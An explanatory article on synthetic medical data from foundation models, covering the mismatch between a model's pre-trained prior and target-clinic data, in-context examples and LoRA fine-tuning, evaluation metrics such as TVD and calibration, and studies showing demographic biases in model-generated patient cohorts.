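# Synthetic medical data from foundation models: pre-trained knowledge, target data and what benchmarks miss

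## How do pre-trained models generate medical data, and what should the data match?

Synthetic medical data are artificial patient records, clinical notes or medical images that stand in for real ones. Hospitals, health agencies and researchers use them where real data are confidential, scarce or slow to obtain. The older method is to train a statistical model or neural network on one real dataset and then draw new records from it. More recently, researchers have turned to foundation models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the report that introduced the term, defines a foundation model as any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. Large language models are the best-known kind, and text-to-image models, which turn a caption into a picture, are another.

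Definitions of synthetic data differ on what makes the data good. *Synthetic data, synthetic trust* (Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard, 2025) holds that the data should mimic the characteristics and statistical properties of real-world data. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) instead adopts a definition from a Royal Society report, in which a purpose-built model or algorithm generates the data to solve some data science task. A general language model does not fit this second definition well, since nobody built it for the task or for the hospital in question.

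Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have a certain disease. Someone asks a language model for a thousand artificial patient records without telling it anything about the clinic, and 400 of them include the diagnosis. These numbers are invented, but such an excess is plausible because medical writing is mostly about people who are ill. The 40% rate reflects the model's pre-trained prior, the distribution of outputs it produces from pre-training when it has no data from the place it should represent. That place is the target domain, which here is a clinic but could also be a population, a type of scanner or a type of document. The gap between 40% and 10% is a distribution shift, a difference between the distribution of the data a model learned from or produced and the distribution where somebody will use it. Grounding is the degree to which generated data follow evidence from the target domain,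 supplied through the prompt or further training, and these records have none because the model received no such evidence.

### What each use asks of the data

Whether the 40% matters depends on what the clinic wants the records for. It does no harm if the clinic wants to teach students what a hospital database looks like or check that a program runs. The *Artificial data pilot* from England's National Health Service is an extreme example of data made for such uses. Its software summarizes each column of the real hospital data separately as a table of frequencies, and a disclosure panel reviews the summaries. A second program then picks every field of every artificial record at random from these tables, so a five-year-old can end up in the geriatrics department. The service offers the data for teaching and for building and testing data pipelines, and states that nobody can use it for analysis.

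The Czech Republic went further with a system that keeps the tables, formats and selected links of its national health registries but often inserts each category regardless of how common it really is (Komenda, Klimeš and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows*). Researchers write database queries against the artificial tables, and authorized staff then run them on the real ones. The team did not measure statistical similarity because that was not a goal.

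Other uses need much more, so the UK's Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), which supplies primary care records for research, publishes different grades of data. The sample dataset from CPRD (2023) resembles the real database in structure, formats and links between tables, and is meant for training and testing tools. The datasets in CPRD's *New synthetic datasets to assist COVID-19 and cardiovascular research* also replicate complex clinical relationships, so that researchers can run statistical analyses on them in place of real data.

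That last purpose, sharing, is the most demanding. The wish for it is understandable. *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data* lists five examinations of what happens when researchers ask the authors of studies for individual-level data; the requests succeeded in 58%, 46%, 25%, 14% and 0% of cases. A hospital that releases artificial records instead wants outsiders to reach the answers that the real records would have given. Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?*, write this as two requirements. The first is validity. If S is the real dataset and S̃ the synthetic one, then

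f(S) ≈ f(S̃)

should hold for every analysis f that the user cares about. The second is privacy: an attack on the synthetic data should give about the same result whether or not any particular patient's record was in S. The records with 40% prevalence fail on validity at once, because the simplest f is the share of patients who have the disease.

The two requirements also conflict. An attacker who obtains accurate enough answers to enough simple questions about a dataset can reconstruct most of its records, even if the answers come from artificial patients. Kulynych and colleagues conclude that sharing synthetic data works only for a narrow set of analyses that the data holder fixes in advance. The US Census Bureau did roughly this for its 2020 census, when it chose which population statistics to preserve and added calibrated noise. Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022), in their report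 for the Royal Society, *Synthetic Data*, call it a common misconception that synthetic data are inherently private.

Augmentation means adding synthetic cases to a real training set. Let Q be the distribution of patients on whom a hospital will use a prediction model. The synthetic cases help if the model trained with them makes a smaller error on Q than the model trained without them. Nobody analyzes the synthetic records, so they need not match the proportions of sick and healthy patients in Q. A developer might even make 40% of them sick on purpose, to show the model more sick patients, but those patients must resemble real ones. The developer also needs some real data from Q to find out whether the error fell. Kulynych and colleagues describe a hospital that augments its data, sees better results in its own cross-validation, and then deploys the model on a different patient population,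 where the gain may vanish or reverse.

Augmentation is most tempting for rare conditions, but it is also hardest to check there, because a hospital that lacks cases for training also lacks them for testing. Koul and colleagues warn against generating 1,000 records from ten Native American patients, because the larger dataset would still have only the diversity of ten people. A related use is adding generated control patients to a small clinical trial in the hope of estimating the treatment effect more precisely. The accuracy of that estimate can't be tested, because the true effect is what the trial is meant to measure.

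### One hospital's data or everybody's text

*A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard task for tables as learning the statistical distribution of an existing table and producing a new table with the same columns that closely approximates it. A Gaussian copula, one of the simpler methods described in *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care* (Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues, 2026), turns every column into numbers, replaces each number with its rank position in the column, and maps those positions onto a bell curve. It then estimates the correlations between the columns, draws new points with the same correlations, and reverses the mapping to get back to values such as ages and blood pressures. A generative adversarial network instead trains two networks against each other, one to produce records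 and the other to tell them from real ones.

All such generators learn only from their training table, which keeps them close to the target domain. If six of the clinic's 60 records are from patients with the disease, a generator trained on all 60 will give the disease to roughly 10% of its artificial patients. But it has only six sick patients to learn from, and if all six are over 50, it has no basis for producing a sick 30-year-old. *Synthetic Hospital* (2026), which builds its artificial patients from public teaching material, also points out that generators trained on protected records retain the legal access restrictions of those records.

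A foundation model has the opposite strengths. Its training text included many descriptions of the disease in young and old patients, but none of the clinic. Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2023) argue in *Curated LLM* that this prior knowledge is most useful when fewer than 100 real records exist, because so few records may not represent the full distribution of patients. A language model can also use the meaning of a column name, for example by connecting "ejection fraction" with heart failure, whereas a copula uses only the numbers in the column. In Kulynych and colleagues' terms, the pre-trained model is an outside source of information, and it helps augmentation if it contains something about the target that the hospital's own data lack. However, the model's prior knowledge also produced the 40% figure.

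### Three ways to use a foundation model

The simplest way to generate medical data with a pre-trained model is to use a prompt alone. The user describes the task and the columns or type of note, and perhaps adds a role for the model to play and some rules on format. The model's pre-trained knowledge fills in whatever the prompt doesn't specify. *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* (Rao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 59 biomedical studies, most of them on text. Prompting was the main method in 44, and in 25 the prompts consisted of detailed instructions. Only 12 studies put worked examples in the prompt.

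A second way is to put evidence from the target domain into the prompt. This can be statistics, for instance that 10% of patients have the disease and that their median age is 58. No patient record then leaves the hospital, an advantage that *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity*, a study of hip-fracture data, stresses for research across several centers. But each statistic informs the model only about the quantity it describes. The two above don't include how often the disease occurs together with diabetes, so that still comes from the model's prior.

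The evidence can also be in-context examples, which are real records that the user puts in the prompt for the model to imitate, without changing its weights (the numbers set in training). Seedat and colleagues write a prompt that contains a description of the dataset and its columns, the real records as text, and an instruction to generate new and varied records from the same distribution. Real records show relations between columns that a short list of statistics can't. But a few records are a poor guide to proportions, and Rao and colleagues put the usual number at two to five. If 10% of the clinic's patients have the disease, five randomly drawn records will include no case 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). More examples help, but even with more, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TabGen-ICL*, model the output as a mixture of the examples' distribution and the model's prior.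 Permission can also be an obstacle. Users of MIMIC-IV, a large, widely used database of hospital records, may not upload its data to closed commercial models.

Some prompts include passages retrieved from medical guidelines or reference works. This can make a record more medically accurate, but it does not ground the record in the clinic, because a guideline does not contain the clinic's case mix.

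The third way is fine-tuning, which trains the pre-trained model further on target data and changes its weights. *On The Role of Prompt Construction In Enhancing Efficacy and Efficiency* (2024) describes how a method called GReaT does this for tables. GReaT rewrites each row as a sentence such as "age is 61, sex is female, diabetes is no", then trains a language model on these sentences to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), as in pre-training. The trained model can then write new rows from a prompt that contains no values, and a program turns them back into a table. Clinical notes need no conversion, and developers can put a label such as "readmitted" before each note during training so that they can later request notes of that kind. For images, they train a text-to-image model on scans with captions.

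Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which takes specialized hardware. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA uses W + BA, where B is typically 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so training adjusts about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Both methods need enough real records. Seedat and colleagues caution that a model fine-tuned on fewer than 100 records may overfit, meaning it learns chance features of those records as if they were general patterns. Fine-tuning moves the model from its prior towards the target data, and how far it moves has to be measured.

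### Fidelity, utility and privacy

Evaluations of synthetic health data mostly measure three things: fidelity, utility and privacy. Fidelity is how closely the synthetic data match the statistical properties of the real data. Utility is how well they serve a task, which researchers usually measure by training a model on synthetic data and testing it on real data. Privacy is the protection of the real patients behind the data, which evaluators test with attacks, such as trying to work out whether a given person's record was in the training set. Koul and colleagues note that these goals conflict, because the closer synthetic data come to the real data, the greater the risk to privacy. The clinic's ungrounded records are an extreme case, since they were generated without any information about its patients and so reveal nothing about them.

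Most fidelity checks begin with marginal distributions. A marginal distribution is the distribution of one variable taken alone, ignoring its relation to the others. The NHS's artificial data roughly preserve the number of women and the number of 49-year-olds, but not the number of 49-year-old women, which depends on the joint distribution of age and sex. A common way to compare two distributions P and Q is the total variation distance (TVD), half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

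TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. In the running example the variable has two values. The clinic has 10% with the disease and 90% without, the model 40% and 60%, so

TVD = ½ (|0.40 − 0.10| + |0.60 − 0.90|) = ½ (0.30 + 0.30) = 0.30.

Thirty of every 100 artificial patients would need a different diagnosis for the proportions to be right. Fidelity also applies to individual records. *A review on generative AI models for synthetic medical text, time series* gives the example that a female patient should not have prostate cancer, however accurate the overall percentages are.

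When the task is to predict who has or will get a disease, utility is usually measured by AUROC and calibration. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. For example, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should turn out to have the disease. *Prediction of Acute Kidney Injury in Oncology* notes that calibration may get much worse when a condition is more common in one institution than in another.

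The same thing happens if the clinic trains a risk model on its artificial records. If the sick and healthy patients in them look exactly as they should and only the proportions are off, the odds of disease are 0.40/0.60 in the artificial data and 0.10/0.90 in the clinic, so the model overstates every patient's odds by a factor of six. The order of the patients and the AUROC stay the same. But a patient whom the model puts at 20% has a true risk of 4%, so a clinic that calls in everyone above 20% would examine many healthy people.

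## Why can real examples in the prompt fail to override what the model already knows?

The clinic from the previous section could try to correct its 40% figure by putting some of its own records into the prompt. Fang and colleagues describe the result with a short formula. P_llm is the model's pre-trained prior, P_ic is the distribution of the in-context examples, and P_gen is the distribution of the records that the model generates:

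P_gen = λ·P_llm + (1 − λ)·P_ic

The weight λ ranges from 0, where the output follows the examples, to 1, where it follows the prior as if the prompt contained no examples. Fang and colleagues expect λ to fall as the number of examples grows, but to stay close to 1 in practice because a prompt can hold only a limited number of examples. The formula is an assumption. They defined it after looking at plots of generated data, and nothing in how a language model works guarantees that its output mixes two distributions this way.

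### What the formula means for the clinic

Suppose that λ is 0.2 and that 10% of the patients in the examples have the disease, as in the clinic. The share of sick patients in the output is then 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%, which is much better than 40% but still too high. The clinic can compensate by choosing unrepresentative examples. If only 2.5% of the example patients are sick, the share in the output is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%, which is correct.

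With λ = 0.6, representative examples give 24% + 4% = 28%. No choice of examples can bring this down to 10%, because the prior alone contributes 24% even if every patient in the prompt is healthy. Changing the examples can work only if the prior's contribution, λ × 40%, is at most 10%, which requires λ ≤ 0.25.

The same limit applies to columns with many values. Solving the formula for the examples that the clinic would need gives

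P_ic(x) = (P_target(x) − λ·P_llm(x)) / (1 − λ)

for every value x. A probability can't be negative, so λ must not exceed P_target(x) / P_llm(x) for any x. A column with hundreds of diagnoses sets hundreds of such limits, and the strictest one decides. If the model sometimes generates a tropical disease that the clinic never sees, the ratio for that disease is 0, and no examples will remove it entirely.

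The formula also gives a way to estimate λ. When the examples match the target, the TVD between output and target is λ times the TVD between prior and target. In the clinic this is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, the gap between 16% and 10%. Dividing the output's TVD from the target with examples by its TVD without them should therefore give λ.

### Choosing examples to fill the gaps

The plots behind the formula each show 2,000 artificial houses in California by latitude and longitude. When Fang and colleagues gave the model only the column names, it generated a plausible spread of locations. Adding randomly chosen real houses to the prompt brought the pattern closer to the real one, but the prior still dominated. When they used only example houses from one fixed range of latitude and longitude, the generated houses followed those examples closely. This last result is hard to reconcile with a λ near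 1, because a strong prior would still have placed houses across the rest of the state. It suggests that λ depends on which examples are in the prompt as well as on how many. Fang and colleagues suspect that a model imitates examples best when they share a simple pattern.

Their method, TabGen-ICL, uses this. It generates records in batches, and after each batch a program looks for the real records, called the residual, that would do most to close the gap between the generated data and the real table. Trying every possible subset would take too long, so the program picks one column at random and groups the real records by their value in it. It adds each group in turn to the generated records, checks which group brings the total closest to the real table, and uses up to 500 records from that group as the next examples. If the clinic's first batch contained too many sick patients, the next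 examples might be healthy ones.

Fang and colleagues tested this on five non-medical tables with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, comparing it with the random examples that Seedat and colleagues use. The average error in the marginal distributions fell from 10.6% to 9.1% with GPT-4o and from 13.2% to 11.4% with GPT-4o mini. The output also covered more of the variety in the real data, although with GPT-4o the individual records became slightly less realistic. The gains were modest, and both errors remained well above the 1.4% of TabSyn, a generator trained on the full tables.

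Prompting did better when real data were scarce. When Fang and colleagues cut one table down to between 100 and 3,000 rows, the quality of several trained generators dropped sharply, while both prompting methods held up. But choosing the residual then had almost no advantage over random examples, because the whole training set could fit in the prompt. The clinic's 60 records would also all fit, so it could not correct its 40% figure by selection unless it left some of them out.

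### Examples as evidence

A model's output might mix its prior with the examples because the model treats examples roughly as a statistician treats evidence. If a statistician's prior counts as much as m patients, 40% of them sick, and the statistician then sees n real patients, 10% of them sick, the combined estimate is (m × 40% + n × 10%) / (m + n). This is the mixture formula with λ, the weight on the prior, equal to m / (m + n). If m is 10, λ is 0.2 after 40 examples and 0.09 after 100.

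In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with coins, for which they could calculate the correct answer. They read the probability of heads directly from several open models. Every model favored heads before it had seen any flips. When the prompt stated the coin's bias in words, models without instruction training still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80%, whatever the stated bias. Actual flips in the prompt worked better. Three flips already helped, though even 100 did not completely close the gap to the correct probability. The models updated roughly as the statistician would, but they gave recent flips more weight than old ones, so they behaved as if they had seen fewer examples than the prompt contained. In one model family ranging from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models did no better.

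In a similar test in *BayesBench* (2026), models' predictions usually moved in the right direction over 100 flips. Smaller models often stayed too close to the middle, while larger ones frequently pushed their predictions towards 0 or 1, far beyond what the flips justified. The mixture formula can't produce this overshoot, because a weighted average always lies between the prior and the examples.

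Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, use a more cautious formula, whose weight depends on the number of examples and which allows for the model to distort them, for instance because of their format or length. They tested four open models of about 7 to 70 billion parameters on tables that included diabetes and thyroid data. They altered a set fraction of the 20 to 100 examples and measured how far the output shifted. Skew in the examples carried over into the generated records. If a hospital's examples are strong enough to pull the output away from the prior, they also bring in whatever is unrepresentative about the records it chose.

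### The study of categorical prior lock-in

In *Categorical Prior Lock-in*, Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta (2026) measured how much examples in the prompt change each column of the output. They used two instruction-trained open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They tested them on three public tables, none of which is medical. Credit has 1.3 million card transactions, Adult has 32,561 census records, and Bank has 11,162 records from a bank's marketing data.

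Every prompt described the columns. For most numerical columns, it gave the range and summary statistics such as the median. For categorical columns, it listed the allowed values if there were fewer than 20. It gave the frequency of each value only for the label that a prediction model would be trained to predict, such as whether a transaction was fraudulent. The prompt also contained 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 or 100 real records. Each call to the model produced one new record, and Pelusi and colleagues collected 10,000 valid records for each setting in each of three runs.

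The numerical columns improved quickly. With ten examples, Qwen's average TVD for them fell from 0.49 to 0.21 on Credit, from 0.55 to 0.18 on Adult and from 0.44 to 0.22 on Bank. The categorical columns moved more slowly, and on Credit they hardly moved at first. Their average there was 0.63 without examples, 0.61 with ten and 0.38 with 100. At 100 examples, most of the remaining error was in the eight columns with 12 or more possible values:

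| Table | Column | Possible values | TVD, Qwen2.5-7B | TVD, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | job | 494 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Credit | state | 51 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Credit | category | 14 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Adult | native country | 42 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Adult | education | 16 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Adult | occupation | 15 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| Bank | job | 12 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Bank | month | 12 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

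The eight columns all had a TVD of at least 0.21 with both models, while the other 15 categorical columns, which have nine values or fewer, had a TVD of at most 0.16. Pelusi and colleagues call this pattern categorical prior lock-in because they think the output stays tied to the frequencies from pre-training.

Some of the error in the 494-value job column is unavoidable. The most common job makes up 0.75% of the records, so 100 examples can cover at most 75% of the table. A model that only repeated the jobs it had seen would therefore have a TVD of at least 0.25, but Qwen's was 0.83. Limited coverage explains even less of the error in the columns with 12 to 16 values. A random sample of 100 real records has an expected TVD of 0.12 to 0.14 in those columns, while the two models' TVDs ranged from 0.21 to 0.58. A program that drew values at random from the 100 examples would probably have done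 better than either model.

The three runs agree closely, but they may have used the same examples. With 100 examples in the prompt, the error in Credit's gender column varied by only about 0.001 between runs. Separate random draws of 100 people would normally differ by several percentage points in their share of women. The small spread may therefore be a poor measure of how much the results depend on which records are in the prompt.

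### The missing fraud cases

Fraudulent transactions make up 0.58% of Credit, so 10,000 generated records should include about 58. With prompting alone, neither model generated any fraudulent records in any run, even though every prompt included the 0.58% rate.

The sampling settings could explain this without any lock-in. Pelusi and colleagues used a common setting called top-p, at 0.95, which keeps the most likely next tokens until their probabilities add up to 95% and discards the rest. If a model gives "not fraud" its correct probability of 99.42%, that option alone exceeds 95%, so even a perfectly accurate model would never generate a fraud unless the other columns of a record made fraud much more likely than usual. The study also used a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely outputs even likelier. At that temperature, a model that gave the clinic's disease its correct probability of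 10% would generate it in only 6% of patients, if the diagnosis is a single yes-or-no token. With both settings, a disease that 3% of patients have could disappear from the data except in patients at obviously high risk.

### What LoRA fixed and what it broke

Pelusi and colleagues compared prompting with LoRA fine-tuning on 10% or 50% of each table. With 10%, Qwen's average categorical TVD was 0.065 on Credit, 0.034 on Adult and 0.032 on Bank, which is 4.5 to 5.8 times lower than with 100 examples in the prompt. The TVD of the job column fell to 0.155. Fine-tuning also restored some fraud cases, about 9 per 10,000 records after training on 10% of the table and 15 after training on 50%, but this is still only 15% to 26% of the real rate.

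LoRA had far more data to learn from, since 10% of Credit is 129,668 records, against 100 in the prompt. Pelusi and colleagues give two reasons to think that data volume does not fully explain the difference. Training on 50% of a table instead of 10% lowered Qwen's categorical TVD by at most 0.016. The fine-tuning method GReaT and the generative adversarial network CTGAN also trained on 10% of the rows, and both had higher categorical errors than Qwen with LoRA on all three tables. On Adult, GReaT did no better than Qwen with 100 examples. However, they did not fine-tune on 100 records, the comparison a small clinic would need.

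Mistral's results were much worse. After training on 10% of the data, its categorical TVD was lower than with 100 examples on all three tables, but its numerical columns were worse than with the best prompts. In addition, 41% of its Credit records, 12% of its Adult records and 5% of its Bank records failed the format checks. After training on 50% of the data, the failure rate rose to 43% on Adult and 26% on Bank, and the model produced no valid Credit records in 1,000 attempts. Pelusi and colleagues used one set of LoRA settings per model, so other settings might have avoided this.

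Fine-tuning also brought the output closer to the real records. To measure this, Pelusi and colleagues took the average distance from each synthetic record to the nearest real one, using only numerical columns, and divided it by the average distance from each real record to its nearest real neighbor. A ratio below 1 means the synthetic records are, on average, closer to real records than real records are to each other. LoRA gave ratios of 0.57 to 0.99, while prompting always gave ratios above 1.

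That does not make prompting safer, because the average doesn't show near-copies. With 100 examples in the prompt, 11% of Qwen's Credit records were almost identical to a real record in their numerical columns, against at most 0.1% after LoRA. Pelusi and colleagues also ran two attacks designed to detect whether the generator had seen a given record. The attacks found nothing after prompting, and their best AUROC after fine-tuning was 0.511, barely above chance. For a hospital, the near-copies are the more obvious worry, since the examples in its prompt would be real patients' records.

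### Does one λ fit these results?

Pelusi and colleagues did not fit the mixture formula. The estimates below are a new calculation from their published averages and not a result of their study. Each one divides Qwen's average TVD with examples by its average TVD without them:

| Table | λ, categorical, 10 examples | λ, numerical, 10 examples | λ, categorical, 100 examples | λ, numerical, 100 examples |
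|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Adult | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Bank | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

In the formula, each record comes either from the prior or from the examples, so λ has to be the same for every column. On Credit with ten examples, λ is 0.97 for categorical columns and 0.43 for numerical ones, so no single value fits. The two values also differ on Adult and Bank with ten examples, but they converge on Adult with 100, so the formula fits better when the prompt has more examples.

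Individual columns differ even more than the averages. With ten examples, λ for Credit's columns is 0.56 for state, 0.93 for transaction category and 0.99 for job. For gender it is 3.6, which is impossible for a weight. Qwen's gender error rose from 0.12 without examples to 0.44 with ten. Mistral's gender split was almost perfect without examples, and a single example raised its error to 0.39. If the table has about as many women as men, Mistral gave that one record nearly 80% of the weight, while its choice of transaction category barely changed. For gender, the models followed a few examples too closely, which is the opposite of lock-in.

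Dividing the two errors gives λ only if the examples match the target, and ten records can't match a column with 494 values, so part of the 0.99 for job reflects missing coverage rather than the prior. Taken literally, the formula also implies that a share 1 − λ of the output consists of copies of the examples. With the numerical λ of 0.43, more than half of Qwen's Credit records at ten examples would be copies, but the study found only 0.08% near-copies. The formula is still useful for the clinic because it explains why representative examples can leave a bias and why lopsided ones can correct it, but it isn't reliable for predicting how a particular column will come out.

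### Other explanations for the gap

Pelusi and colleagues attribute lock-in to frequencies from pre-training, but they present this as an interpretation and did not measure how often the values occur in training text. Other causes could produce the same pattern.

One reason is that language models are poor at drawing random values, even when they have learned roughly the right frequencies. Sidorenko (2025), in *A Note on Statistically Accurate Tabular Data Generation Using Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o generate records for 10,000 Californians, each with an age group and an ethnic group. When the prompt requested a whole table, all six ethnic groups came out about equally common. Native Americans made up 12.6% of people aged 25 to 54, against a real figure of 0.4%. When the model filled in one cell at a time, 99.7% of people in that age group were Asian or Pacific Islander. Sidorenko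 then had the model state the percentages and let a program draw from them. This gave 40.0% Latino and 34.3% White for the same ages, against real figures of 41.7% and 31.8%. The total variation distance (TVD) for that age group works out at 0.37 for the whole-table method and 0.03 for the stated percentages.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found the same failure with much simpler tasks in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*. They had models draw a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability, one digit per call, more than a thousand times. Models up to Gemini 3.0 Pro failed, and changing the temperature or letting the model reason first did not fix it. Results for equal probabilities became reasonably accurate when the prompt listed all the earlier draws. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) also reports that models sample better when they generate many values in one response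 than in separate calls. Pelusi and colleagues used the harder setting, generating one record per call with the same examples every time, so some of the lock-in they saw might disappear if the model generated more records per call.

Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, may be another reason. Both of Pelusi and colleagues' models had been through it. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared raw and instruction-trained versions of three model families on tasks that require adapting to examples in the prompt. Instruction training lowered accuracy significantly in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. In a separate test of how closely output probabilities match a target distribution, the instruction-trained version was further off in 20 of 21 cases. Gu and colleagues saw a similar difference with digits. The instruction-trained Qwen3-8B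 put 66% of its probability on one digit and 31% on another, while its raw version gave no digit more than 14%.

These comparisons don't show which part of post-training is responsible. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested one possible cause by training models towards one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. As training continued, the models became worse at answering from the opposite side, even when the prompt explicitly told them to. The questions are very different from patient tables, but the experiment shows that one-sided training can cause this kind of loss.

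Pelusi and colleagues argue that a general loss of diversity should have affected numerical and categorical columns alike, which did not happen on Credit. This argument is weaker than it looks because the prompt gave statistics for the numerical columns but, apart from the label, no frequencies for the categorical ones. The numerical TVD is also lenient because it divides each column into 50 bins of equal width. Most transaction amounts are small and fall into the lowest bin, so almost any generator scores well on that column.

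The statistics can't be the whole explanation either, because they were in the prompt from the start, and without examples Qwen's numerical error was still 0.49. The prompts also stated the fraud rate, but no fraud appeared. Gupta and colleagues' raw models likewise failed to follow a stated bias, although instruction-trained models followed it somewhat better. A later section covers a separate remedy, which is to state the frequency of every category in the prompt.

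The number of possible values also matters, but it is not the only factor. Credit's state column has 51 values and Bank's month column has 12, yet both models did better on state, possibly because the Credit prompt linked state to map coordinates and gave statistics for them. Pelusi and colleagues also tested an artificial column of 50, 100 or 500 values with up to ten examples, and found a TVD of 0.70 to 0.99. The 500-value result is weak evidence about the prior, because the ten most common values cover only about 12% of the data. Even a generator that copied its examples perfectly would have a TVD of at least 0.88.

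Several of these causes probably act together, and they call for different remedies. If the model is poor at random sampling, the clinic can generate records in batches or have a program do the sampling. If post-training is the cause, a model without it might do better, and Pelusi and colleagues name this as the natural next test. Better examples help most if the pre-training frequencies are at fault.

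### From job titles to diagnosis codes

A hospital's diagnosis column resembles the job column because standard coding systems have thousands of codes, most of them rare. A diagnosis that 0.5% of patients have is missing from 100 randomly chosen records 61% of the time. We can therefore reasonably expect lock-in there, but this is an inference, because Pelusi and colleagues did not test any medical tables. Diagnoses might also be easier to generate accurately than jobs, because a patient's age, sex and laboratory values predict the diagnosis much better than a card transaction predicts the customer's occupation.

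Recasens and colleagues used medical tables, but their diabetes and thyroid data each serve to predict a single condition, so their results do not show how a model would generate a long list of diagnoses.

Larger models give mixed results. Among the commercial models that Fang and colleagues compared on the California table, GPT-4o matched the marginal distributions best and clearly beat GPT-4o mini, but Claude 3 Sonnet did no better than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Gu and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B both failed at random drawing. They also told Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, picking each equally often. Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected its least-picked server in about 0.1% of calls.

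None of these studies repeats the lock-in experiment with a large model and a column of diagnosis codes. The clinic can run a small version itself by generating a thousand records without examples and a thousand with them, then comparing the diagnoses in each set with those in its own records. If the TVD falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the examples have removed a quarter of the error, and the clinic should look at which diagnoses make up the rest.

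## Which patients do the models invent when no target data are given?

In the mixture formula, P_llm is the distribution of what a model generates without evidence from the target domain. Researchers have measured parts of it for patients by asking a model hundreds of times for a patient with a named disease, then comparing the race, sex or age of the invented patients with epidemiological data.

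### GPT-4 and the typical patient

Most later studies follow the design of *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024). The researchers chose 18 diseases and wrote ten prompts for different kinds of case description, such as a case report or a one-line summary. They ran each prompt 100 times per disease and compared the resulting 1,000 patients per disease with US figures from the medical literature.

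For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that usually affects the lungs, GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of 1,000 cases, female in 835, and a Black woman in 810. Black Americans and women have a higher risk of the disease, but only about a third of US patients are Black. Women made up 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis cases and 96% of the multiple sclerosis cases in which GPT-4 gave a sex, compared with about 74% and 76% of real patients.

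These prompts asked for a case, not a random member of a population. A teacher writing a single case of multiple sclerosis would reasonably make the patient a woman, and if GPT-4 does the same every time, the share of women goes from 76% to nearly 100%. The counts therefore don't prove that the model lacks the right figure. Sidorenko's test with Californians also showed that GPT-4o could state a distribution fairly well and still fail to generate it.

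The sampling settings explain only a small part of the excess. Zack and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7, which would raise a correct probability of 76% to about 84% if a single token decides the sex. Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 had little effect on their results.

Whatever the reason, a risk model trained on these 1,000 sarcoidosis patients would have only 34 non-Black patients to learn from.

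### Exaggerated differences

The sarcoidosis and multiple sclerosis results exaggerate a real association, with the correct direction but too large a difference between groups. A model can also default to one group and generate much the same kind of patient whatever the disease. Or it can erase a real association, so that groups that differ in reality come out alike. The distinction matters because correcting one of these errors can cause another.

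Larger models do not necessarily exaggerate less. Researchers generated 140,000 health records for 20 diseases with seven open models of 1.8 to 34 billion parameters. With Qwen, the share of sarcoidosis patients who were Black rose from 13% for the smallest model to 35% for the 7-billion version and 93% for the 14-billion version. With Llama 2, it fell from 88% for the 7-billion version to 54% for the 13-billion version. More than a third of the smallest Qwen model's records lacked the patient's race or sex or were otherwise unusable, so its more moderate figures are not a sign of quality.

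### Default patients

Some invented patients follow a default, such as being male, that has little to do with the disease. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, asked GPT-4 and GPT-4o for 1,000 cases each of 15 cardiovascular conditions and compared them with national US data. In GPT-4's cases, 90% of heart failure patients and 88% of hypertension patients were men, compared with about half of real patients. GPT-4 overrepresented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points.

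GPT-4o generated too many men in 11 conditions, by 19 points on average, and too many women in the other four, by 17 points. It was closer to reality than GPT-4, but its errors went in both directions. Always asking for more women, a correction that suits GPT-4, would have made GPT-4o worse in those four conditions.

In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-mini for 250 UK patients each, without demographic instructions, and compared them with the 2021 census of England and Wales. All of GPT-3.5's patients were between 25 and 47 years old. GPT-4-mini's were between 25 and 56, and 71% of them were in their late forties. Women made up 35% of GPT-3.5's patients and 7% of GPT-4-mini's. GPT-4-mini used only nine full names, and 186 of its patients had the first name John.

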